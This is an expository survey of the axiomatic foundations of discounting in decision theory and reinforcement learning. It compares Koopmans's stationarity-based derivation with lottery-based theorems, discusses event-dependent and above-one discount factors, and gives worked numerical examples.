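Some multipliers below 1 are equivalent to a risk that the process will stop. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that one can remove a discount factor γ from a decision process by raising the probability of termination from T to 1 − γ(1 − T). With γ = 0.9 and T = 0.2, the new probability is 0.28. A multiplier of 2 can't be interpreted this way, because the probability of continuing can't exceed 1.

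### Additivity, and an exception at zero

Memorylessness allows an agent to prefer the worse of two evenings followed by the worse of two days. Suppose a party has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, while a quiet evening has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The next day, the agent can see a concert worth 10 or a film worth 9. The party followed by the concert is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and the quiet evening followed by the film is worth 1 + 9 = 10. The agent therefore prefers the quiet evening and the film, even though it would choose the party or the concert if it considered each choice on its own.

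To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh introduce a stronger axiom, additivity. For any two histories h₁ and h₂, lotteries A, B, C and D, and probability p,

p(h₁·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1−p)D

must hold exactly when

p(h₂·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₂·B) + (1−p)D

Memorylessness lets us change the beginning of a whole lottery, while additivity lets us change the beginning of one branch even if the other branches differ. The authors concede that additivity is hard to interpret, and suggest judging it by a consequence: an agent that satisfies it can plan each part of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed.

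Additivity implies that every multiplier is 1. The proof begins with a lottery that gives h or nothing with equal probability. Listing its branches in the opposite order doesn't change it, so ½h + ½ε ∼ ½ε + ½h. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first branch on each side:

½(t·h) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½h

This is the choice about the waiting room with a fair coin. In utilities, it becomes r(t) + m(t)u(h) = u(h) + r(t), so m(t) must be 1 if some history h that can follow t has nonzero utility.

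Some agents that satisfy additivity care only about the state they end in, as a chess player might care only about the final position. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that for such an agent, the utility of a history is the value of the history's last state minus the value of its first. The agent never discounts, so it has no reason to prefer a quick win to a slow one.

Bowling and colleagues state that additivity is equivalent to their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, with every factor equal to 1, and that memorylessness is equivalent to it when the factors may be any non-negative numbers. The second claim is slightly too broad, because a factor of 0, like that of a game's final move, violates memorylessness. They assume in their proof that γ(t) is above 0. To include 0, we can weaken memorylessness to require only that A ≽ B implies t·A ≽ t·B. The argument from gambles still works, except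 that the gap between t·B and t·W may now be zero.

For an agent that isn't indifferent between all histories, the conditions allow the following factors.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Factors it allows |
|---|---|
| Additivity | 1 only |
| Temporal γ-indifference, as in the Markov Reward Theorem | From 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness | Any number above 0 |
| Memorylessness in one direction | 0 or any number above 0 |

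The upper limit of 1 on γ in the Markov Reward Theorem is therefore stipulated. Nothing else in the five axioms would prevent an event from having a discount factor above 1, which would give more weight to what follows it.

### Factors that a designer chooses

Reinforcement learning researchers had practical reasons for letting the discount factor vary. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, assigned a factor between 0 and 1 to each combination of a state, an action and the next state. One formula then covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue forever.

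White also explained why the factor should belong to the event rather than to a state. In a task with three states in a row, suppose the agent finishes an episode by moving right from the third state, which returns it to the first. That move needs a factor of 0. If the designer attached the 0 to arriving in the first state, a move left from the second state would also end the episode. Attaching it to arriving in the third state would end the episode one move early.

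In a second example, a simulated taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a penalty of up to 0.2, or up to 0.4 with a passenger on board. White gave the pickup a discount factor of 0.1 and every other event a factor of 0.99, and the taxi found the best route, with a total reward of −7.7. With a factor of 0 for the pickup, the total fell to −8. The taxi avoided turns on the way to the passenger but did not account for the larger turning penalties after the pickup. When White instead applied the factor of 0 to the state of having the passenger on board at the pickup point, the taxi kept returning there and never delivered anyone.

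White judged the routes by their undiscounted totals and used the discount factors to help the program find a good route. A factor of 0.1 for the pickup therefore doesn't mean that anyone cares only a tenth as much about the passenger's journey. In theory a constant factor should have led to the same route, but numerical imprecision prevented this. The experiment supports varying the factor as an engineering device, but it doesn't show that there is a reasonable preference that a constant factor can't express.

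### A preference that no constant factor can express

Pitis offers such a preference in his Cliff Example. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It may jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The second column of the table gives the utilities Pitis assigns, and the third gives the values that follow if we use a constant discount factor of 0.9 and choose rewards to match the last five rows.

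| Route | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start high, jump to the middle, then to the low path | 70 | 70 |
| Start in the middle, jump to the low path | 80 | 80 |
| Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay in the middle for one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |

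With the constant factor, the middle path ranks above the high path, although the agent prefers the high one. No other constant factor below 1 fixes this. Adding a one-step wait on the middle path before a prospect worth 80 lowers its value to 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, the same wait lowers a value of 70 to 60, so the reward must be 60 − 70γ. Repeated forever, these rewards are worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) and (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). The first is 10 more than the second for every γ below 1, but the agent values the high path 50 more than the middle path.

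If the factor may vary, the following rewards and factors reproduce every utility in the table.

| Event | Reward | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step along the high path | 25 | 0.5 |
| Step along the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Step along the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |

For example, the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and the wait followed by two jumps is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

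The example works even if we compare only plans that begin in the same place. Wider comparisons may seem odd because, as Pitis admits, an agent only ever chooses between plans that begin where it stands. He defends them by imagining a designer who must rank the agent's possible starting points from behind a veil of ignorance. On the high path, going down now has a utility of 70, going down after one step 60, and never going down 50. The agent is indifferent between waiting one step and tossing a fair coin to decide between going down now and never going down. On the middle path, the corresponding utilities are 80, 70 and 0, so the agent is indifferent between waiting one step and a gamble with a 7/8 chance of going down now and a 1/8 chance of never going down. With a constant discount factor, the chance of going down now would have to be the same in both gambles.

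A designer could keep the discount factor constant by making the rewards depend on how long the agent has already spent on each path, but then the reward would no longer depend only on the event.

### Pitis's axioms

The Cliff Example matters only if its utilities are rational. Pitis argues that they are because they satisfy all seven axioms he proposes for rational planning. The first four are versions of the expected utility axioms. He applies them to pairs (s, Π), where s is a state and Π is a policy the agent follows from there. He uses pairs because a history would leave out risks the agent took but escaped, and a policy may be good from one state and bad from another.

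He assumes that preferences between these pairs don't depend on the time or on earlier events. If they do, we can redefine the states so that two histories lead to the same state only if they end in the same original state and leave the agent with the same preferences over policies. This can make the assumption hold for any agent, but it may require uncountably many states even when the original process had only a few.

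The first of the three new axioms is the *irrelevance of unrealizable actions*. If two policies produce the same process from s, the agent is indifferent between them. For example, the agent is indifferent between two driving plans that differ only in what to do in a town that neither plan passes through.

The second is *dynamic consistency*. When an agent in state s is about to take action a, it must rank any two policies for afterwards as it would if it had already taken the action and were facing the resulting lottery over next states. Pitis doesn't require the ranking to hold once the agent learns which state it has reached, since a plan that is better on average may be worse in a particular state.

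The third, *horizon continuity*, requires that if the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to another policy, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows. On the high path, jumping down after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps is worth 70, 60, 55 and 52.5. These values approach 50, the value of staying there forever.

Writing aΠ for taking action a first and following Π afterwards, Pitis derives

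U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and Γ is positive. The proof is the one for memorylessness. By dynamic consistency, the utilities before and after the action rank policies alike, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their own route simpler, because it adds one axiom where Pitis adds two and an assumption, and because it ranks finite histories instead of pairs of states and policies.

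Horizon continuity limits how large the factors can be in the long run, but it isn't used to derive the recursion. Pitis proves that the expected product of the factors along any stationary policy shrinks to 0 if there are finitely many states and the utilities of different policies vary enough, in a technical sense. A single factor can still be as large as we like if later ones are small enough to compensate. The seven axioms allow a constant factor below 1 but don't require one, since the Cliff Example also satisfies them all.

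### Can a factor exceed 1?

R. F. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, obtained recursions of the same form but concluded that no factor exceeds 1. Their argument relies on repeating an event endlessly. Suppose event t has a factor of 1.2 and two prospects differ in utility by 1. Putting t before both widens the gap to 1.2. Doing so ten times widens it to about 6.2, and a hundred times to about 83 million. If utility is bounded above and below, the gap can't grow without limit, so the factor can't exceed 1.

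The limits on utility come from a further premise in Epstein's model, that consumption in each period lies between 0 and a fixed maximum and that utility is continuous in a sense that makes the distant future insignificant. This premise also rules out a factor of exactly 1. An event with a factor of 1 must have a reward of 0, since otherwise the rewards from repeating it would add up without limit. Repeating the event before any prospect therefore doesn't change the prospect's value. But as the repetitions increase, the history approaches one in which the event goes on forever, so every prospect would have to be as good as that endless history.

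Pitis replies that an agent needs no preferences about histories that can't occur. A chess program has no reason to evaluate a game in which a player makes the same pawn move again and again. To show that a factor above 1 can be harmless, he changes the Cliff Example so that the agent slips from the high path to the middle path on half of its attempts to stay there. He also raises the factor for such an attempt from 0.5 to 1.2. If the agent never slipped, its discounted rewards would be 25, 30, 36 and so on, growing without limit. But it almost certainly will slip. Suppose that it tries to stay high and jumps to the low path as soon as it finds itself in the middle, which is worth 80. The utility X of this plan satisfies

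X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

so X is 182.5. Only half of the attempts succeed, so what the agent expects from the high path shrinks by a factor of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 at each step.

Economists use the same kind of long-run condition. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes decision processes in which the discount factor depends on the state, the action and the next state. The usual results hold if every factor is at most some fixed number below 1, and the book also proves them under weaker conditions. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) calls its version "eventual discounting" and gives a test for it. In one model, the factor is 1.02 in some periods, and the test requires 1.02p to be below 1, where p is the probability that the high factor persists. Earlier work with the model had considered values of p up to 0.82, for which 1.02p is at most 0.84.

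These results show that best plans can exist when some factors exceed 1. Whether such preferences are reasonable depends on whether they should still hold in a different environment. The agent on the slippery cliff has a finite utility for staying high only if it slips more than one time in six. On a cliff dry enough that it slipped less often, the expected sum would be infinite, and the agent could no longer compare plans by their utilities. Pitis's reply therefore defends a preference only in the environment it was designed for. Bowling and colleagues treat goals as prior to any environment, which makes it harder to dismiss a history as impossible. But their histories are finite, so each has a finite utility even if its events have factors above 1. The argument from endless repetition therefore needs the extra assumption that utility is bounded.

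### Premises that make the factor constant and below 1

We can make the factor constant by assuming the same break-even odds for every event. Epstein instead assumes, without mentioning odds, that preferences between lotteries over the first two periods don't depend on what happens from the third period on. Given his other assumptions, he proves that this holds if and only if utility is a sum of rewards discounted by one factor strictly between 0 and 1.

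For finite histories, the premise comes close to this result but leaves one other possibility. Two events followed by a history h have the utility

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)u(h)

If h never affects how the agent ranks lotteries over the two events, the product γ(t₁)γ(t₂) must be a constant a plus a multiple b of r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂), by the uniqueness of utility. Rearranging gives

γ(t₁)[γ(t₂) − b·r(t₂)] = a + b·r(t₁)

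The right side doesn't involve t₂, so γ(t) − b·r(t) must be the same number k for every event. Substituting k + b·r(t) for γ(t) then shows that, unless all rewards are equal, either b is 0 and the discount factor is constant, or k is 1 and the discount factor is 1 + b·r(t).

The raffle buyer is an example of the second case, with b = −1. Whatever tickets come later, this buyer ranks the first two by the chance that both lose. Epstein can exclude such agents because his histories never end and he assumes that the agent prefers some endless histories to others. A buyer who keeps buying tickets with at least some minimum chance of winning is certain to win eventually, so all such endless histories are equally good. Epstein also notes that a premise about the first period alone would be too weak, because it would allow any factor of the form a + b·r(t), such as 0.9 for an event with a reward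 of 0 and 0.8 for an event with a reward of 1.

If the discount factor γ is constant, horizon continuity requires it to be below 1 in any task that can go on forever. Suppose an agent can repeat an event any number of times n before choosing between two continuations whose utilities differ by d. The two resulting plans differ in utility by γⁿd. As n grows, both utilities must approach that of repeating the event forever, so γⁿd must approach 0, which requires γ to be below 1.

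Is any of these premises a demand of rationality? Consistency, at least, doesn't require a constant discount factor. Memorylessness already ensures that an agent that prefers A to B after t still prefers A once t has happened, whatever the multipliers are. This answers the usual complaint about unusual discounting, that it makes people abandon their own plans.

Epstein's premise rules out letting tomorrow influence how one spends this evening. With the numbers above, the party is better than the quiet evening if what follows is worth less than 2, and worse if it is worth more. It seems sensible to go out before an idle day and stay in before an important one. A defender of constant discounting could answer that we have described the events badly, since a concert heard with a hangover is a different event from a concert heard after a good night's sleep. Described that way, the same behaviour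 may well fit a constant factor. But the description of the second event then includes part of the past, and if we may always add more of the past, we can fit a constant factor to any preferences.

The premises that keep the factor below 1 are no easier to defend as requirements of rationality. Bounded utility rules out an agent that values each additional happy year as much as the last, however many there are. Pitis describes impatience as a desire to make finite outcomes matter when the horizon is infinite. That gives a theorist a reason to want infinite sums to converge. But an agent whose histories all end can add up its rewards without discounting and still satisfy memorylessness and every axiom of expected utility.

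## How can discounting be derived without probabilities?

Temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness both concern gambles, which make it possible to say how much better one prospect is than another. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) used no gambles. He considered a planner who ranks infinite consumption programmes and knows exactly what each contains. A programme x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) lists the consumption in every period, and U(x) is its utility.

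Without gambles, any increasing function of U represents the same ranking of programmes, so we can't yet ask whether a delay shrinks the gap between two of them. We have to measure the gap using trade-offs between periods instead.

### The five postulates

Koopmans looked for axioms on preferences over consumption programmes that yield a discounted sum. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* compares this project with von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation of expected utility. Below, (a, x) is the programme that starts with consumption a and then follows x, delayed by one period.

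*Continuity* requires that small changes in consumption change utility only slightly. For every programme x and every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that |U(y) − U(x)| < ε whenever y differs from x by less than δ in every period. Koopmans also required the same δ to work for every programme exactly as good as x.

*Sensitivity* requires that first-period consumption can affect utility, so that U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x) for some a, b and x. This excludes a planner who cares only about long-run average consumption, which no single period can affect.

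*Independence* has two parts. If U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y), so what comes later never changes which first period is better. If U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y), so the first period never changes which future is better. The agent who chose a party before an idle day and a quiet evening before an important day violates the first part.

*Stationarity* requires that U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries*, describe a job candidate who is indifferent between two universities. One pays 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and the other pays 5, 23 and 2. A new law delays the start of the academic year by a month and requires either university to pay her 7 for that month. Under stationarity, she remains indifferent. She makes both comparisons on the same day, so the axiom doesn't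 determine whether she would stick to a plan as time passes.

The last postulate requires a *best and a worst programme*, so that every other programme has a utility between theirs.

Koopmans needed to assume stationarity for only one first-period consumption a, because the second half of independence extends it to all the others. Together, these two assumptions amount to memorylessness for sure programmes.

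### A recursion that need not be a sum

Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, give a short proof that these conditions make a programme's utility depend only on the utility of its first period and the utility of the rest. Choose any programme z and let u(a) = U(a, z) be the utility of consuming a before z. If u(a) = u(b), then by independence U(a, x) = U(b, x) for every x, so the first period affects utility only through u. If U(x) = U(y), then by stationarity U(a, x) = U(a, y), so the remainder affects utility only through U. There must therefore be a function W such that

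U(a, x) = W(u(a), U(x))

Economists call W the aggregator. For a discounted sum, W(u, U) = u + γU, but W can take other forms.

For example, a period might be lean, modest or plentiful, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The discount factor is 0.5 after a lean or modest period and 0.8 after a plentiful one, and both reward and factor vary continuously between these levels. A programme's utility is the reward for its first period plus that period's factor times the utility of the rest. The worst programme is lean forever, with utility 0, and the best is plentiful forever, with utility 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. More consumption in any period is better, whatever comes before or after it, and all five postulates hold.

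Suppose two plans differ only in the first two periods, and both are followed by x. Two modest periods are worth 1.5 + 0.25U(x) in total, and a lean period followed by a plentiful one is worth 1 + 0.4U(x). The two modest periods are better if the future is lean, by 1.5 to 1, but the lean period followed by a plentiful one is better if the future is plentiful, by 5 to 4. A discounted sum with one constant factor can't reproduce this reversal, because x would add the same amount to the value of both plans.

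The recursion also holds for some planners who violate the postulates. Becker and Boyd give the example of a planner who judges a programme by its worst period, so that W(u, U) is the smaller of u and U. This planner is indifferent between (1, 2, 2, …) and (1, 3, 3, …) but prefers 3 forever to 2 forever, so these preferences violate stationarity.

### The condition that makes utility additive

To obtain a sum, Koopmans's 1972 treatment adds a condition on trade-offs between the first two periods. For any consumptions a, b, c and d and any programmes x and y,

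(a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) exactly when (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y)

This rules out the reversal in the example. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call the condition initial-tradeoff independence and show how far stationarity extends it. If preferences over periods 1 and 2 don't depend on the rest, then neither do preferences over periods 2 and 3, since we can put the same period in front of everything. The same goes for periods 3 and 4, and for every later pair. These pairs overlap, and a theorem that William Gorman published in 1968 shows that preferences over *any* group of periods must then be independent of the others. It follows that utility is a sum,

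V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …

with one function for each period. Bleichrodt and colleagues first prove this for programmes that become constant after some point.

John Hicks objected to such sums in 1965, arguing that how much consumption a person would give up now for more in a later year should depend on what they expect to consume in the years around it. Becker and Boyd add that a constant discount factor leads to strange results in economic models. If households differ in their discount factors, the most patient one ends up with all the capital, and the others spend their wages on interest. These objections apply to the condition on trade-offs but not to stationarity, since the recursion alone lets patience vary with consumption.

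### Why successive weights have a constant ratio

Suppose a household consumes only bread, and all the programmes below are the same from the third period on. The household is indifferent between (1, 0), one loaf now and none next period, and (0, 4). It is also indifferent between (4, 0) and (1, 4). Going from 0 to 1 loaf in the first period therefore makes up for losing 4 loaves in the second, and so does going from 1 to 4. The two steps must be equal in utility, so if u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(4) = 2.

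We have measured differences in utility without gambles. *Derived strengths of preference relations on coordinates* (Wakker, 1988) studies this way of deriving strengths of preference from an ordinary ranking.

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of the first three periods. The first indifference requires w₁ × 1 = w₂ × 2, so the second period has half the weight of the first. If the same period, with c loaves, is added to the start of both programmes, stationarity implies that the household is still indifferent between them. The programmes are now (c, 1, 0) and (c, 0, 4), so w₂ × 1 = w₃ × 2, and the third period has half the weight of the second. Repeating this step shows that each later period also has half the weight of the one before.

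Stationarity also guarantees that the function u is the same in every period, as in the example. Putting the same period in front of two programmes leaves their order unchanged, so the sums V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … and V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … rank programmes the same way. Two such sums with the same ranking can differ only by a common positive multiple and added constants. If we set each function to 0 at the same level of consumption, then V₂ = γV₁, V₃ = γV₂ and so on, with the same γ throughout.

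### Why the ratio is below 1

So far, γ could be any positive number, but continuity requires it to be below 1. Suppose γ is 1 and adding a feast to the first period of a programme x makes it better by 100. Adding a crumb worth 0.001 to each of 200,000 periods instead makes x better by 200. Smaller crumbs have the same effect if there are enough of them, so a programme can differ from x by as little as we like in every period and still be better than x with the feast. This violates continuity, which requires programmes close enough to x to stay worse than x with the feast. If γ is above 1, later crumbs count for more, so fewer are needed. If γ is 0.9, adding a crumb worth 0.001 before discounting to every period, forever, makes x better by only 0.01.

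Bleichrodt and colleagues reach the same conclusion from constant programmes. Let R(a) be the utility of consuming a forever. Removing the first period of such a programme leaves the same programme, so

R(a) = u(a) + γR(a)

If γ is 1, u(a) must be 0 for every a, which contradicts sensitivity. If γ is above 1, then R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ), so a higher u(a) makes R(a) lower. The agent then prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days, but prefers bread forever to cake forever. For example, suppose γ is 2, and u is 1 for cake and 0 for bread. Cake for three days followed by bread forever is worth 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, bread forever is worth 0, and cake forever is worth −1.

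Both arguments depend on the future being endless, and neither assumes that anyone wants good things sooner. Over three periods, equal weights of 1, 1 and 1 cause no difficulty, and neither do rising weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.44. According to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans concluded that an endless future rules out a negative discount rate, because there would be no utility function to maximise.

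How much continuity assumes also depends on which programmes count as close. Koopmans called two programmes close if they differ little in every period. Some later theorists, including Bastianello and Faro, count them as close if they differ little over a long enough initial stretch, whatever happens after that. Continuity in this second sense directly requires the distant future to matter very little, so a proof that relies on it comes near to assuming impatience. Koopmans's version is less open to this objection because it considers only small changes. But it still requires a small change in *every* period to have a small total effect, and someone who gives all periods equal weight has no reason to accept that.

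### What Koopmans proved about impatience

An agent that prefers consumption a to b is impatient between them if it prefers the programme (a, b, x) to (b, a, x), where x is the consumption that follows. If the agent's utility is a discounted sum, it is impatient for every x, because the utilities of the two programmes differ by (1 − γ)(u(a) − u(b)).

Koopmans's 1960 result on impatience covers the more general recursion but is weaker. In his abstract, he claims that the postulates imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs". Epstein likewise describes the 1960 article and a sequel by Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson as establishing impatience in certain zones of the space of programmes. HET Website goes further and presents positive time preference as a necessary consequence of the five postulates. Its informal argument is that two programmes with the same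 first period are alike for a while, so they should differ less than their remainders do. This doesn't follow. Suppose two endless programmes are identical except that one has an extra feast in its first period. If we put the same period in front of both, they still differ by one feast, now in the second period. That difference is smaller only if a later feast counts for less, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

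Diamond obtained a related impossibility result in 1965, about treating all periods of an endless future equally.

### The gap over unbounded utility

Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that Koopmans never stated exactly which programmes his planner ranks. Koopmans claimed his result only when there is a best and a worst programme, but speculated that it would extend to other programmes if he dropped that postulate. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that, without the postulate, his remaining conditions still force u to be bounded if the planner ranks every possible programme.

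Suppose consumption can be any amount of money from 0 up, and u has no upper limit. With γ = 0.5, a programme whose successive utilities exceed 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has an infinite discounted total, because each period adds more than 1. Every such programme must rank above every programme with a finite total, so the values of U fall into a lower part for finite totals and an upper part for infinite ones. The lower part has no highest value, because we can improve any programme in it by adding a little to the first period. The upper part has no lowest value, because we can make any programme in it slightly worse and still have an infinite total. But Koopmans assumed that the values of U fill an unbroken interval, so the point where the two parts meet would have to be the highest value of the lower part or the lowest value of the upper part. Since neither exists, no programme can have an infinite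 total, and u must be bounded.

This excludes functions that economists commonly use, such as the square root and the logarithm. Peter Fishburn found the same unintended consequence in Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility.

Bleichrodt and colleagues repair the theorem by letting the planner rank fewer programmes. The ranking must include every programme that eventually becomes constant. It may also include any other programme that is exactly as good as some constant programme and is *tail robust*. A programme x is tail robust if, whenever x is better than consuming b forever, following x for long enough and then switching to b is also better than consuming b forever. The same must hold with "worse" in place of "better".

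We admit programmes by tail robustness, which refers only to preferences. Checking that their discounted totals are finite would use the formula to state the axioms from which we want to derive it. If consumption doubles every period and u is the square root, utility grows by a factor of about 1.41 each period. The programme is then tail robust if 1.41γ is below 1, which is true when γ is 0.7 but false when γ is 0.75.

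A complete and transitive ranking that satisfies these two conditions, along with sensitivity, stationarity, initial-tradeoff independence and a weaker form of continuity, can be represented by a discounted sum with γ between 0 and 1. The converse also holds. Preferences determine γ uniquely, and they determine u up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant. The repair makes the source of impatience easier to see, because continuity now applies only to programmes that are constant after a fixed date, and tail robustness rules out a γ above 1 instead of continuity.

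For programmes that stay within fixed limits, we can replace tail robustness with *monotonicity*. This requires that if one programme is at least as good as another in every period, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better in some period, it is better overall. The agent that preferred cake on any given day but bread for eternity violates this condition. Monotonicity is hard to reject, and it doesn't refer specifically to the distant future. A critic of impatience who accepts stationarity and the condition on trade-offs would do better to deny that we can rank all endless programmes than to reject monotonicity.

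### Bringing gambles back

Epstein extended Koopmans's approach in 1983 to lotteries over endless programmes. He kept stationarity and the second half of independence, now applied to lotteries, and added expected utility. The result is the recursion from the previous section,

U(c, x) = r(c) + γ(c)U(x)

with γ(c) strictly between 0 and 1. Epstein thus anticipated the event-dependent factors of the later theorems by some forty years.

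Gambles narrow down the aggregator. In the 1960 recursion W could be a curve, but here it must be a straight line in U(x), for the same reason as in the proof from memorylessness. This yields impatience everywhere, even though the factor varies. If we swap the first two periods, the future x has the weight γ(a)γ(b) in either order and cancels out, which leaves

U(a, b, x) − U(b, a, x) = r(a)(1 − γ(b)) − r(b)(1 − γ(a))

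The right side is positive exactly when r(a)/(1 − γ(a)) exceeds r(b)/(1 − γ(b)), that is, when repeating a forever is better than repeating b forever.

Epstein also proved that such an agent, offered a fair coin toss between a better and a worse future, would rather delay the worse one. Similarly, an impatient person who dislikes doing tax returns more than spending an hour in a waiting room would do the tax returns second.

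He took his result as an "intriguing demonstration" that uncertainty contributes to impatience. But the uncertainty in his theorem adds gambles to the options the agent must rank, so the axioms apply to more comparisons. It doesn't make any future less likely to arrive, as a risk that the process will stop would.

A variable discount factor also affects how the agent ranks gambles that distribute good and bad periods differently over time. Suppose a good period has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and every period after the second is bad. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether the first two periods are both good or both bad. In the other, one is good and one is bad, and the toss decides which comes first. The table shows the expected utility of each gamble.

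| Factors | Two good or two bad | One of each, in either order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 after any period | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 after a good period, 0.9 after a bad one | 0.9 | 0.95 |

With a constant discount factor, the agent doesn't mind whether good periods come together. If the factor falls as consumption rises, the agent prefers to spread them out. Epstein thought a rising factor was as reasonable a priori as a falling one. He assumed a falling one in his model of economic growth because a rising one tends to make the economy's long-run position unstable, a reason that doesn't concern anyone's preferences.

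### Continuous time and unknown probabilities

Hara (2016), in *Characterization of stationary preferences in a continuous time framework*, extends both approaches to consumption in continuous time. The weight at time t is e^(−δt), for a constant rate δ, and an integral replaces the sum. One of his theorems uses the axioms of Bleichrodt and colleagues, and the other uses Epstein's axioms to obtain exponential discounting as a special case of Hirofumi Uzawa's model, in which the discount rate varies with consumption.

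Epstein's theorem uses lotteries with known probabilities, which an investor or a government rarely has. Bastianello and Faro therefore use Savage's framework, in which payments depend on an unknown state of the world and the agent's own probabilities are inferred from its choices. They derive the discounted sum of expected utilities from an axiom they call *strong stationarity*. Under this axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two uncertain income streams remains indifferent if we insert the same uncertain payment into both streams in some period and delay everything from that period on by one period.

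They also give a reason to doubt this axiom. A firm can invest in solar power, which earns a subsidy of 10 if the Democrats win an election, or in carbon, which earns 10 if the Republicans win. The firm thinks both results are equally likely and is indifferent between the investments. If the subsidies instead come a year later, and every firm gains 7 in the original year if the Republicans win, strong stationarity implies that the firm should still be indifferent. But with solar it now gets 10 if the Democrats win and 7 if the Republicans do, while with carbon it gets 0 or 17. A cautious manager may well prefer solar, because the firm then gains something whoever wins.

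Bastianello and Faro allow for this manager's preference by applying the axiom only when the inserted payment rises and falls with the later ones, so that it can't serve as a hedge. Weights that needn't add up to 1 then replace probabilities. Suppose each party's victory has a weight of 0.4, utility equals money and we ignore discounting. Solar guarantees 7 and pays 3 more if the Democrats win, so it is worth 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.2. Carbon guarantees nothing and is worth 0.4 × 17 = 6.8. Before the delay, both were worth 4. The manager's preference for solar is therefore compatible with a constant discount factor, and the departure from strong stationarity reflects an attitude to uncertainty.

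### The two routes compared

The table sets Koopmans's derivation, as completed in 1972 and repaired in 2008, beside the derivations from lotteries over finite histories.

| | Sure programmes | Lotteries over histories |
|---|---|---|
| Object of preference | Endless programmes, known with certainty | Lotteries over finite histories |
| Measure of differences in value | Trade-offs between periods | Break-even odds |
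| Axiom about timing | Stationarity | Temporal γ-indifference or memorylessness |
| Source of a constant factor | Stationarity with independent trade-offs in the first two periods | The same odds for every event, as an extra premise |
| Source of a factor below 1 | Continuity, tail robustness or monotonicity over an endless future | An extra premise, since the axioms allow a factor of 1 |
| What remains free | The value of γ, the shape of u and all attitudes to risk | The reward and factor of each event |

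Because Koopmans's conditions don't constrain attitudes to risk, an agent can satisfy all of them and still violate temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent ranks sure programmes by their discounted totals with γ = 0.5, but ranks gambles by the expected square root of those totals. Putting a period with a reward of 1 before programmes worth 16 and 0 changes their totals to 9 and 1, so the gap between the square roots falls from 4 to 2. For programmes worth 48 and 16, the totals become 25 and 9, and the gap falls from 2.93 to 2. The break-even probability of the delayed prospect is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.59 for the second, so no single factor fits the agent's gambles, even though its trade-offs between periods in sure programmes imply a factor of exactly 0.5.

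## What does the discount factor say about an agent's preferences?

The agent in the last example has a factor of exactly 0.5 when it trades one sure period against another, but no single factor when it gambles. A discount factor therefore describes an agent's preferences only over a particular set of comparisons. In the theorems about lotteries over histories, the comparison involves two prospects, A and B, and an event t that may come before either of them:

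γ(t) = [u(t·A) − u(t·B)] / [u(A) − u(B)]

The denominator is how much it matters to the agent whether it gets A or B, and the numerator is how much this matters if t comes first. For example, if one job is better than another by 10, but only by 9 when a month of unpaid leave comes before either, the discount factor for that month is 0.9.

The factor doesn't depend on whether the agent enjoys the month. To find out whether the agent would like to have the month first, we need the reward as well as the factor. Putting t before A changes its utility by

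u(t·A) − u(A) = r(t) − (1 − γ(t))u(A)

If the job is worth 50 and γ(t) is 0.9, the delay reduces its value by 5, so the agent will take the leave only if the month itself is worth more than 5. If A is a prison term worth −50, the delay raises its value by 5, so the agent will accept a month worth −4 to postpone it. An agent with a low discount factor prefers to reach good outcomes sooner and bad outcomes later.

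### How far ahead the agent looks

If the discount factor γ is constant, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which researchers often call the effective horizon. The half-life, the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much, is ln 0.5 / ln γ.

| γ | Value of 1 at every step | Half-life in steps | Steps that supply 90% of the value | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
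|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 22 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 230 | 0.37 |
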